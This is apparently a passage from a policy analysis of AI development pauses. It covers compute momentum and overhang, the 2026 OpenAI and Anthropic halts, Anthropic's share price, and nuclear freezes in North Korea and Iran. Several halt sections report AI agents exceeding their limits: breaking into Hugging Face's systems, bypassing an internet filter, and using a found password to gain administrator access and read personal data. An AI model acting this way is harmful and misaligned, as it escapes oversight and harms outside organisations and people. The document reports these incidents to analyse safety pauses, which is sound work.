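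Outsiders could not see much of this progress. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models behind the findings finished training between July and October. A ban on release would not have stopped Anthropic's staff from using them. METR's companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration.

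### What AI assistance adds to a pause

METR's finding changes how much growth to expect in a normal year in the momentum example. If the rate of progress doubles in logarithmic terms, effective compute grows 225x a year (15 × 15) instead of 15x. Hardware still supplies only 5x, so algorithms must supply 45x, up from 3x.

Now suppose that building stops, staff keep their AI assistants, and algorithms again improve at half their logarithmic rate. Effective compute grows by a factor of √45, or 6.7x, during the pause. That is 35% of the new yearly growth, but 70% of the company's previous yearly growth. At the low end of METR's range, with progress only 1.3 times as fast as before, effective compute would grow 2.6x during the pause, or 35% of the previous yearly growth.

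A 45x yearly improvement in algorithms is hard to believe. It may partly reflect reinforcement learning aimed at the kind of well-specified tasks that the index measures. The lower figure seems a safer guide to general capability, and is still well above the 20% in the original example.

The 45x figure would require algorithms to progress 3.5 times as fast as before in logarithmic terms. In Greenblatt's formula, labour alone could achieve this only if the company's effective workforce grew 9.6-fold, and he doubts that anything close to that has happened. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written about an earlier model, he called even a fourfold speed-up of the company's labour very unlikely.

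Tadepalli argues that research compute probably grew too. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but companies also use chips to test ideas. When AI assistants help researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them. If labour and research compute grew together, each would need to rise only 3.5-fold.

This lowers the share of the gain attributed to AI. In the formula, labour accounts for 55% of the gain when both inputs grow equally, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below 50%, and says the conclusion doesn't depend on this particular formula. However, he infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, and it can't be confirmed from the public version of METR's study.

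The disagreement affects what a payer should restrict. Suppose Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace. If AI assistance accounts for 80% of the extra speed, banning internal use of AI would slow the company by about 40%. If it accounts for less than half, the ban would slow the company by less than 25%, and limiting research compute would matter more. Tadepalli favours limits on research compute. AI assistants also run on chips, so a tight enough limit would restrict them too.

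### Whether the end of a pause brings a jump

In the original example, a company restarts after a pause with 8.7x the effective compute it had when it stopped. If the company needs six months to train and test a model that uses all of that compute, it makes 9.6 months of ordinary progress in that time. That is 1.6 times the normal pace, but more gradual than the sudden jump that people who worry about overhang expect.

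AI Futures Project's "dry tinder" argument concerns a much larger accumulation of compute. Kokotajlo fears that the United States and China might have ten or a hundred times as much compute if Plan A collapsed. At the ordinary rate of 15x a year, effective compute would grow by those multiples in only about 10 and 20 months. But the extra chips could also speed up research. By Greenblatt's formula, a hundredfold increase in research compute makes software progress about eight times as fast with the same human workforce.

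The effect would be even larger if AI systems could do all the research, because more chips would then provide more researchers as well as more experiments. Under the formula, a hundredfold increase in both would make progress a hundred times as fast. This estimate extrapolates far beyond any data and leaves out the likelihood that good ideas become harder to find. Still, it shows why a stock of chips is much more dangerous just before AI automates research than several years earlier.

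AI Futures Project accepts this risk and prefers progress during a slowdown to come from hardware, because inspectors can guard a data centre but can't stop a secret project from copying a leaked algorithm. Extra chips also let developers choose training methods that are safer but less efficient. One estimate from within the group is that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening in its first ten years, so Plan A relies on being able to destroy the new data centres.

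The restart would probably be slower, for several reasons. Training takes time, and a company that has never run a cluster of the new size will have to find and fix the cluster's faults. More chips can shorten a run of a given size, but safety tests and repeated rounds of post-training don't shrink in proportion. These delays matter most after a short pause. They would do little to limit the effect of a hundredfold accumulation, because a company could use the chips for research while it prepared the large run.

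A pause might also reduce the money available for construction. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a cycle in which revenue pays for compute and better models bring in more revenue. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8x in 2026 to date. If a pause interrupted that growth and companies' compute grew only 2.5x in a year (an invented figure), effective compute in the example would grow 4.3x, and momentum would fall from 80% to 54%.

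This effect would be weaker if sales were still allowed during the pause or if computing contracts could not be cancelled. Cash compensation could even replace the lost revenue and keep construction going.

Some sceptics of overhang also point out that researchers need large experiments to find many of the best algorithms, so fewer improvements would be waiting when the pause ended. Barnett's results suggest that perhaps half of these algorithms require such experiments. The work of Gundlach and colleagues complicates the argument, because an improvement whose value grows with scale could still add to the overhang. Researchers could discover it on small models, where it helps only a little, and notice that its advantage widens as the models grow. They would gain almost nothing from it during the pause but a great deal in their first large run afterwards, especially if the company had kept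 building data centres.

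## What AI companies kept running in the pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their frontier work in 2026 without outside payment, but kept selling models and doing smaller-scale research. The halts show what work the two companies continued when they were free to choose and, in OpenAI's case, how soon a stopped run restarted.

### OpenAI's August halt

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also saw early signs that Astra, its next model, could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, gives both as reasons for slowing down.

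Axios had reported the delay eleven days earlier in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans, so the government apparently didn't order the delay. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the company was pausing only some of its work on Astra and still meant to release it.

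OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) gives the fullest account. The company stopped some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it isolated its training systems, added monitoring and strengthened its alignment training. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs, meant for future versions of Astra, until it had set safety and security requirements for them. It restarted the large frontier run on August 28.

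Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was continuing smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products. AFP reported that Astra's rollout began on September 3, six days after the large run restarted. The release didn't depend on that run, which was for later versions.

By September 1, OpenAI had resumed the large run but was still pausing some smaller experimental ones. A company that wanted to protect its next product would choose that order, though OpenAI may simply have finished securing the large run's environment first.

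OpenAI said in Fortune that it had "incurred great cost" from the halt but gave no figure. Experts estimated that investigating the break-in cost $4 million to $15 million in computing, not counting whatever OpenAI lost by postponing its training. OpenAI could have kept using its chips during the halt, because it was still running experiments and serving customers. A government can therefore learn very little from the episode about what OpenAI would charge for a similar halt.

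OpenAI reported safer behaviour from Astra. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to get into the surrounding security systems in 56% of attempts, and Astra never did. But OpenAI credits Astra's alignment to several long-running projects, some of which changed its pretraining, so two weeks of extra work can't explain all the improvement.

### OpenAI's wider pause in September

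OpenAI paused much more of its work in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any inference in which they used tools. The Associated Press connected the pause to a different problem, the probing of US government websites by OpenAI's agents over the summer.

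The restriction on tools makes this the broadest halt of the year. An AI system that can't run code or open files is a poor research assistant, so the pause would have removed much of the AI help that speeds up work on the next model. OpenAI's researchers could still think through problems themselves, and they could presumably still use less capable models.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This condition sets no date, and OpenAI decides when it has met it.

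Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the pretrained base model for further training. If so, the company gave up a product but could release a successor after another round of post-training.

### Anthropic's release holds and its summer pause

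Anthropic's longest halt of 2026 was a delay in releasing its model Mythos. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In April, the company had called Mythos too dangerous for the public. It is also holding some newer models back from general release until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse.

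A release hold can cost a company a lot of revenue, but it leaves research inside the company untouched.

Anthropic also paused some training in the summer, after losing control of agents during cybersecurity tests, as OpenAI had. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes four models that reached real systems because somebody had left a test environment connected to the internet. Their sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model found a stored password, used it to become an administrator on another organisation's system and read someone's personal data.

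Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. The pause lasted several weeks, according to the company's August 31 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A company can train one model in many environments, so it can drop the risky ones and keep training in the rest. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22.

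### Anthropic's postponed pretraining run

In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the November sequel, he announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Amodei's main reasons were to better protect the model's weights and to improve its alignment, and he said no incident had prompted the decision.

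Anthropic postponed a run rather than interrupting one. On October 26, before the original November start date, it disclosed the decision in its S-1, the prospectus that a US company files before selling shares to the public. A company that postpones a run can keep preparing for it and has nothing to repair when the new date arrives.

According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. It had begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Smaller-scale research continued, and the company was revising its training environments and pretraining data to improve alignment.

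Some of this work could make the next model better as well as safer. Cleaner data and sounder training environments help a developer whatever its motives, and a company might have done some of this work without announcing a delay.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, six weeks would be about half of its lead. But RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks that safety problems slowed OpenAI by about the same amount in the autumn. If so, Anthropic lost little or no ground to its closest competitor by delaying.

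Lifland's estimate of what the delay achieves is much lower. In AI Futures Project's model, postponing the run for six weeks while research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Using the model's median in the rough sum for the delay a payer buys, and assuming no restart time, momentum and overhang would cancel 39 or 40 of the 42 days.

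The next model could still arrive the full six weeks late rather than three days, but with the benefit of six more weeks of research, so that the company soon gets back to where it would have been. The three-day estimate depends on a model of how AI research speeds up, which nobody has been able to test on events like these. Still, a payer who wanted to postpone dangerous capabilities would get very little from a contract that covered only the start of one pretraining run.

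### Fourteen days without the new model

In the same essay, Amodei also announced that for 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its staff won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. They can still use it for safety and security work once the company has judged it safe to use internally. Mynavi News reports that Amodei sees this as a first step towards preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, and that the wait gives researchers time to study the new model. He wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

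Lifland expects Anthropic's two-week wait to matter more than a six-week delay if the company keeps the rule for long enough. If the rule applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone those milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

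The difference arises largely because Anthropic postponed a single pretraining run, whereas the waiting period applies to every model that advances the frontier. A company that trained five such models would be unable to use its newest model as a research assistant for a total of 70 days, though it would have the previous one throughout. The waiting period also slows the process in which each model helps to build the next, which postponing a run mostly does not affect.

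So far Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Tech Trenches points out that the company itself decides what counts as safety work, and that the essay doesn't say whether anyone will check which jobs used the new model. As in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, permission depends on the purpose of the work.

### Whether investors rewarded the delay

MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* reports that Anthropic's shares rose from $91.88 at Friday's close to $106.45 on Monday, November 30, the day the essay appeared. If investors had bid up the price because of the delay, Anthropic's shareholders would, in a sense, have compensated it for pausing.

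The main difficulty is that MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that same day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of the essay. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported a rise of about 11% on the Friday and a further gain of more than 3% before the market opened on Monday. That story appeared 14 minutes before the earliest timestamp on Axios's report of the essay, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Some traders might have read the essay before Axios reported on it, but the shares had clearly been climbing for other reasons.

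The timing within the day also fits index buying. Tech Trenches puts the rise that morning at about 7%, so more than half of the gain came later, closer to when the funds had to buy.

Index buying may not explain everything either. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) notes that SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July. 中财网's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), a Chinese market report, also mentions new "buy" ratings from several banks and bargain hunters who bought after Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price. It does count the essay among the causes, because Amodei's safety plans reassured some investors. An automated MarketBeat alert listed the delay as bad news.

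Investors who liked the essay may have liked a different part of it, where Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own programs and that Claude had sped up this work. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, and Mynavi News links the fall to this passage.

The delay was five weeks old, and anyone who bought shares at the listing on November 19 could have read about it in the prospectus. On November 30 investors learned the dates and the 14-day rule, but those details seem unlikely to have added much to a company's value in an afternoon. More plausibly, the delay had little effect on the price in either direction.

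Even a real reward from investors would differ from a government payment, because a higher share price brings the company no cash until it sells more shares. It does enrich existing shareholders. According to EconoTimes, as many as 303 million previously restricted securities could become eligible for sale on December 15. If each represents one share, the November 30 rise added about $4.4 billion to their paper value. For employees who hold them, a lasting rise would reduce the financial cost of a pause, much as share buybacks would.

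Investors would also have no reason to reward a pause that damaged Anthropic's ability to build its next model, because they buy shares for future profits. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Shareholders who believe in that plan would reward a pause only if they expected Anthropic to come out of it ready to compete.

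### Whether the delay was real

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the run begin in January, so the company is the only source for both. It also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The dates it has given are vague, since a day in November and a day in January can be 5 to 13 weeks apart, and Anthropic has committed only to "at least six".

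Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some new models and be about to use its time and chips to post-train them. It would then be calling an ordinary stage of its schedule a pause. The three newly trained models in METR's study make this more plausible, but they don't show that the company had planned all along to start another run in January.

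The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay was not a complete sham. A company that makes a false statement in one can face legal action from investors and regulators, which is why Tech Trenches itself concludes that "something was moved". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) relays the claim that Anthropic delayed pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The claim is specific enough that it would be false if no such run was due. But Anthropic could have moved the date and still lost very little, because it had other uses for the chips and the people.

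Staff could also expose a fake pause. The pretraining team must know roughly when the run was supposed to start, and Jacob Young, another commenter, expects someone would speak up if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead. RogerDearnaley adds that moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work is itself a sacrifice. A commenter called Afterimage thinks the company would be foolish to throw away its reputation for a small advantage, unless it were within months of building superintelligence.

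These replies are fairly convincing on whether Anthropic changed its schedule, but weaker on whether it slowed down. Employees own shares and may disagree about what counts as a real pause, and the replies could all be true even if the company kept its researchers busy with other work. METR might have been able to say more, but its stay at Anthropic ended on October 29, before the original start date had passed.

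Anthropic had not bound itself to pause either. In February it rolled back its commitment to stop training models that became too capable for it to control, Axios reports. Amodei now says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would recognise that point or why it would then act.

In thezvi's reading of the S-1, Anthropic also told investors that it would not slow the frontier by itself, but in the same document it disclosed a delay it had chosen on its own. These statements are consistent if Anthropic considered a delay of more than a month to one run too small to count as slowing the frontier. Lifland's estimate also implies, roughly, that such a delay is too small to count.

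### How soon the work restarted

The table lists the halts in roughly the order they began. Nearly all of the details, including those reported in the press, come originally from the companies' own statements.

| Halt | Stated reason | What stopped | What continued | Length and restart | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos | Danger to the public | General release | Work inside the company | February to June | Amodei's post, via Tech Trenches |
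| OpenAI: two-week halt | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's cyber abilities | Certain frontier training | Evaluations, other research and customer products | Two weeks, then smaller runs under stricter controls | OpenAI; Fortune |
| OpenAI: large runs | Unfinished safety and security requirements | Large reinforcement learning runs for later versions of Astra | Smaller training runs and preparations for Astra's release | Large frontier run restarted on August 28 | OpenAI |
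| Anthropic: summer pause | Agents that reached outside systems | Higher-risk training environments and some cyber evaluations | Other training and product releases | Several weeks for the environments | The company's August post; prospectus, via NDTV |
| OpenAI: September pause | Agents that got around restrictions | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Human research and work with weaker models, as far as the wording allows | Until OpenAI is confident in its new safeguards | Press Trust of India; Associated Press |
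| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authorised limits in tests | The October release | Reportedly, further training of the base model | No October release; a successor could follow | Wall Street Journal, via Reuters |
| Anthropic: next model | Security of the weights and quality of alignment | The start of one pretraining run | Smaller-scale research and sales | At least six weeks, to January 2027 or later | Amodei's essay, via StanislavKrym; prospectus |
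| Anthropic: waiting period | Preventing full self-improvement | Capabilities research with each new frontier model | Safety and security work with that model | 14 days each time, as a trial | Amodei's essay, via Mynavi News |

OpenAI's large run gives the clearest evidence on restart time. The two-week halt was over by August 18 and the run restarted ten days later, so if it had stopped with the others, it was on hold for at least 24 days. OpenAI says it spent that time working on new safeguards, and mentions no trouble getting chips back or reassembling a team. The run could apparently restart almost as soon as the safeguards were ready.

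OpenAI did not report whether the run soon reached its former pace, which the definition of restart time also requires. Extra monitoring and isolation could slow every later run a little. If a payer required such safeguards before a restart, the requirement might delay the company more than any decay in its pipeline would.

At normal rates of departure, Anthropic would lose very few people in six weeks. thezvi finds $131 billion on hand in the S-1, enough to pay Anthropic's researchers through a far longer pause. thezvi also finds computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, well above the $518 billion that Common Dreams cited, so the company will keep receiving chips during a pause.

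The people whom Anthropic has moved to safety work could make more difference than the people who leave. More than 100 employees were still due to move when Amodei announced the delay, many of them presumably from the teams that would train the next model. If they return to those teams in January, the training run can probably begin fully staffed. Otherwise, Anthropic will have to train its next model with fewer experienced people, which may slow the company for longer than the six-week delay did.

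## What happened when states were paid to freeze nuclear programmes

The AI halts of 2026 lasted weeks and nobody paid for them, so they provide little evidence about long, compensated freezes. Governments have arranged several such freezes for nuclear weapons work. North Korea stopped producing plutonium for eight years in return for oil and the promise of two power reactors. Iran cut back its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Western funders paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. The United States stopped nuclear weapons tests in 1992 but kept funding its ability to resume them.

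### North Korea's frozen reactor

In 1994 North Korea had a small working reactor at Yongbyon, a plant for extracting plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, and two larger reactors under construction. On October 21 it signed the Agreed Framework with the United States.

North Korea was to receive two modern power reactors, which would be less useful for making bombs, and fuel oil until the first was ready. An international consortium, KEDO, was set up to carry this out, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. Under the text of the deal, in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework*, oil deliveries were to start within three months and rise to 500,000 tons a year. Accounts of the first year's deliveries differ. The Congressional Research Service (2002) gives 50,000 tons for 1995, while NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, gives 150,000 tons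 by that October. The United States eventually spent about $400 million on KEDO.

In return, North Korea shut down the working reactor and the plutonium plant and stopped building the other two reactors, but it kept all of them. It also kept about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs, in sealed cans in a pond at the site. According to the Congressional Research Service (2001), the deal put off dismantling the facilities and removing the rods for at least five years.

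Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lived near the site and monitored the frozen buildings with seals and cameras. They could confirm that the reactor was off, but they had no such access to the rest of the country, where North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, a separate route to a bomb. Joel Wit, who coordinated the deal for the State Department, later said that US officials had known about the enrichment work since 1998.

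The United States confronted North Korea over enrichment in October 2002, and KEDO stopped oil deliveries that December. North Korea announced on December 12 that it would restart its reactor, and by the end of the month it had removed the seals and expelled the inspectors. The reactor, which had been shut down for eight years, was running by late February 2003, about two and a half months after the announcement.

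The stored fuel gave North Korea a faster way to build a bomb. By mid-2003 it claimed to have extracted the plutonium from all 8,000 rods, and American visitors found the pond empty in January 2004. North Korea first tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which were half-built when the freeze began and decayed badly over its eight years. The smaller reactor, which was already working before the freeze, survived far better.

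The payment probably didn't cause North Korea to keep its reactor, which it would otherwise have gone on running. But the deal did give it a reason to hold on to the fuel rods, which were to leave the country only as key parts for the new reactors arrived. Until then, the rods were its security against not being paid. KEDO, which was building the new reactors, was years behind schedule and poured the first concrete only in August 2002.

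Although the restart took little time, the payment still bought a delay. By a rough calculation, it set North Korea's plutonium production back a little more than eight years, because nothing on that route improved during the freeze. The oil bought no comparable delay in uranium enrichment. In 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon, which it said held 2,000 centrifuges.

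### Iran's stored centrifuges

Iran's July 2015 deal with the United States and five other powers put far more of its nuclear programme under inspection. At the time, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

Iran received relief from sanctions as compensation. It could sell oil freely again and use money that foreign banks had frozen. The US Treasury estimated that Iran could spend about $50 billion of that money.

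Iran agreed to operate only 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment, all of them its oldest model. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, a level suitable for power reactors, while weapons normally need about 90%. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of this enriched uranium in the usual chemical form. It shipped roughly 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, removed the core of an unfinished reactor at Arak, and filled the core with concrete.

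Iran stored about 13,000 surplus centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment site, and could use them as spare parts. The IAEA monitored the storage hall with seals and cameras, and also monitored the factories that made centrifuge parts. The deal allowed Iran to continue limited tests of several advanced models, so its engineers kept learning.

The United States withdrew in May 2018 and brought back its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for another year while it waited for European governments to make up for the lost trade. Then it broke them one at a time:

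- In July 2019 it exceeded the 300-kilogram limit and, a week later, the 3.67% limit.
- That September it began reinstalling two groups of 164 advanced centrifuges, of types that it had moved into storage under the deal.
- In November it resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground site where 1,044 centrifuges had stood without uranium.
- In January 2021 it returned to enriching uranium to 20%, its highest level before the deal.
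- In April 2021 it reached 60%, which it had never done before.

Iran's nuclear programme passed its pre-freeze level within 21 months of Iran first breaking the deal's limits. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in about 12 days, compared with about 12 months in 2018.

The timetable is weak evidence of how fast Iran could have gone, because Iran spent the first year waiting and then took each step publicly, offering to reverse it if the sanctions ended. This is close to Volpe's description of how readiness is used as a bargaining tool.

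Iran insisted throughout the negotiations on keeping an enrichment programme, so the payment reduced the programme's size but did not create Iran's wish to keep it. The payment may have affected how Iran prepared for the deal to break down. In 2019 the head of Iran's atomic agency said that the country had secretly bought spare tubes for the Arak reactor before filling the originals with concrete. Even destroying a physical part may therefore achieve less than it appears to, though a working reactor requires much more than spare tubes.

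### Grants for Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical and biological weapons lost most of their income. Western governments feared that some would work for Iran, Iraq or North Korea, so they funded civilian research projects to keep these people employed at home.

One of these programmes was the US Department of Energy's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which began in 1994. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), the department claimed to have supplemented the salaries of more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. The financier George Soros paid smaller sums to more people, giving more than 26,000 basic scientists $500 each in 1993, about a year's salary at the time.

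These grants didn't require any weapons programme to stop. The department's projects paid scientists for civilian work on top of their existing salaries, and their institutes remained open. Congress later barred payments to people still working on chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles, but GAO's description of the ban doesn't include nuclear weapons work.

Monitoring was weak. Scientists declared their own weapons experience, and the Russian government refused to provide their résumés. In the payment records GAO found for 97 projects, 54% of the 6,453 participants claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. In one Ukrainian project to develop straw-fired boilers, only 5 of the 24 people paid were on the department's approved list. The department cancelled a Russian project after its leader told GAO that his institute had never done biological weapons research.

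The programme was meant to prevent old weapons knowledge from spreading, but some of its money also helped to preserve the institutes and train a new generation of scientists. GAO interviewed officials at 22 institutes, and those at 10 said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. At least 972 participants in the 97 projects were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons.

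The best-known evidence on whether the grants worked is a survey by Deborah Yarsike Ball, of a US weapons laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about a fifth of the Russian scientists surveyed would consider working in a "rogue" state. The survey covered 602 physicists, biologists and chemists, according to the abstract of the related conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*.

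Ball described the survey's design in a 2004 lecture, which the Wilson Center summarised under the same title as the paper. The respondents worked at 20 institutes, but Russia's atomic ministry refused access to its sites, so the survey excluded many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons. Half of the respondents had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied. Among grant recipients, 12% would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work, compared with 25% of the other respondents.

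Ball and Gerber's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue* concludes that "the programs work". The difference between grant recipients and the comparison group is large, but the grants may not explain all of it. Scientists with good Western contacts were more likely to get a grant and probably had less interest in working in North Korea to begin with. Rejected applicants would have been a fairer comparison group, since most of the scientists in the one used had never applied. Russian grants had no such effect, which suggests that the result isn't simply due to successful scientists being harder to tempt, but Western contacts could still explain it.

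The survey also measured what people said they would consider, not what they did. The State Department programme under evaluation paid for the survey. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, since 12% and 25% of two equal halves average 18.5%, while Ball gave 21% for the whole sample. Weighting or missing answers might explain the gap.

Soros's programme gives better evidence of cause and effect. Scientists qualified if they had published at least three articles in recognised journals since 1988. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) compared scientists just above this threshold with otherwise very similar scientists just below it. Among those near the threshold, a grant raised the chance of still publishing research in 1998–2002 by 40 percentage points, from a base of 50%.

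That estimate is rough because crossing the line raised the share of scientists who received a grant by only about 15 percentage points, so Ganguli had to scale up a much smaller difference between the two groups. The effect appeared outside Moscow, where other jobs and funding were scarce. Within Moscow, she found no effect on whether scientists stayed in science, but the grant did reduce emigration among those who remained in research.

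Payment therefore caused retention more clearly here than in North Korea or Iran. Without it, much of the workforce would have dispersed. Schweitzer (2000) writes in *Swords into Market Shares* that few Russian weapons specialists had sold secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Someone who wanted the old weapons skills to fade might have preferred this dispersal, were it not for the risk that a few specialists would go abroad.

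A National Academies Press volume notes that one or two spies could do serious damage without emigrating, and that grants alone can't prevent determined espionage. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a newer problem that also didn't require scientists to travel. Institutes in the former Soviet Union were training foreign specialists, and Russia closed one course for Iranian students in July 1998.

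There was no restart to time in this case, because Russia never stopped its nuclear weapons programme.

### The American test moratorium

The United States carried out its last nuclear test in September 1992. Its moratorium is voluntary, and no outside party paid for it. The government paid its own laboratories and test site to stay ready to resume testing, which makes this the clearest example of a state deliberately retaining capability.

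In 1961 the Soviet Union surprised the United States by resuming nuclear tests after a pause, according to *Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (2020), a journal article on test readiness. The US military chiefs then made their support for future test treaties conditional on the ability to resume testing.

The moratorium stops nuclear explosions, but the laboratories still carry out subcritical experiments, which use explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) counts 34 since the moratorium began. Staff conduct them underground in Nevada with high-speed instruments, so they practise much of what a real test would require.

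In 1993 President Clinton set a readiness time of 24 to 36 months. Congress wanted a shorter one, and a law reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 2528a* required 18 months from October 2006. The government's nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, had recommended that figure because, according to the Arms Control Association, it would take at least that long to evaluate a fault in the stockpile. The readiness times depend heavily on what kind of test the government has in mind:

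| Date | Type of figure | Time needed | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1992 | Normal practice | About 18 months | A test to gather technical data |
| 1993 | Presidential requirement | 24–36 months | An underground test |
| From October 2006 | Legal requirement | 18 months at most | An underground test |
| March 2010 | Expert estimate | 6–10 months | A very simple test for political purposes, with safety and environmental rules waived |
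| March 2010 | Expert estimate | 24–36 months | A fully instrumented test of a complex problem |
| March 2010 | Expert estimate | Up to 60 months | A test to develop a new capability |
| 2022 | Presidential requirement | 36 months | An existing weapon with limited instruments, assuming legal obstacles are overcome |

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Test Readiness* (2011) describes how US readiness to resume nuclear testing changed with funding. At first the staff and equipment from the last tests were still in place. As people left, reviewers concluded that preparing a test would more likely take the full 36 months. From 2003 Congress provided extra funds, which the NNSA used to replace expired parts, restore instruments and update its safety plans. By 2006 it had regained what the department calls a solid 24-month capability, but it apparently never reached the legal target of 18 months.

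The funding then fell, and since 2010 there has been no separate budget for readiness. Equipment used only for nuclear tests mostly sat in storage with little maintenance. The department had no funded programme to train replacements for the people who had carried out tests, and said it could not fully evaluate replacements even if it trained them. The problem of tacit knowledge therefore arose even in a programme that never closed.

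In this case, payment caused some of the retention. The extra money bought roughly a year of readiness, but the laboratories, the Nevada site and most of the skills would have survived without it, because the country still had thousands of warheads to look after. The Department of Energy says that test readiness was only a secondary benefit of the subcritical experiments.

The Congressional Research Service cites a 2012 National Academies study that found environmental, health and safety requirements would delay a nuclear test more than the technical work would. New safeguards similarly delayed OpenAI's large training run in August.

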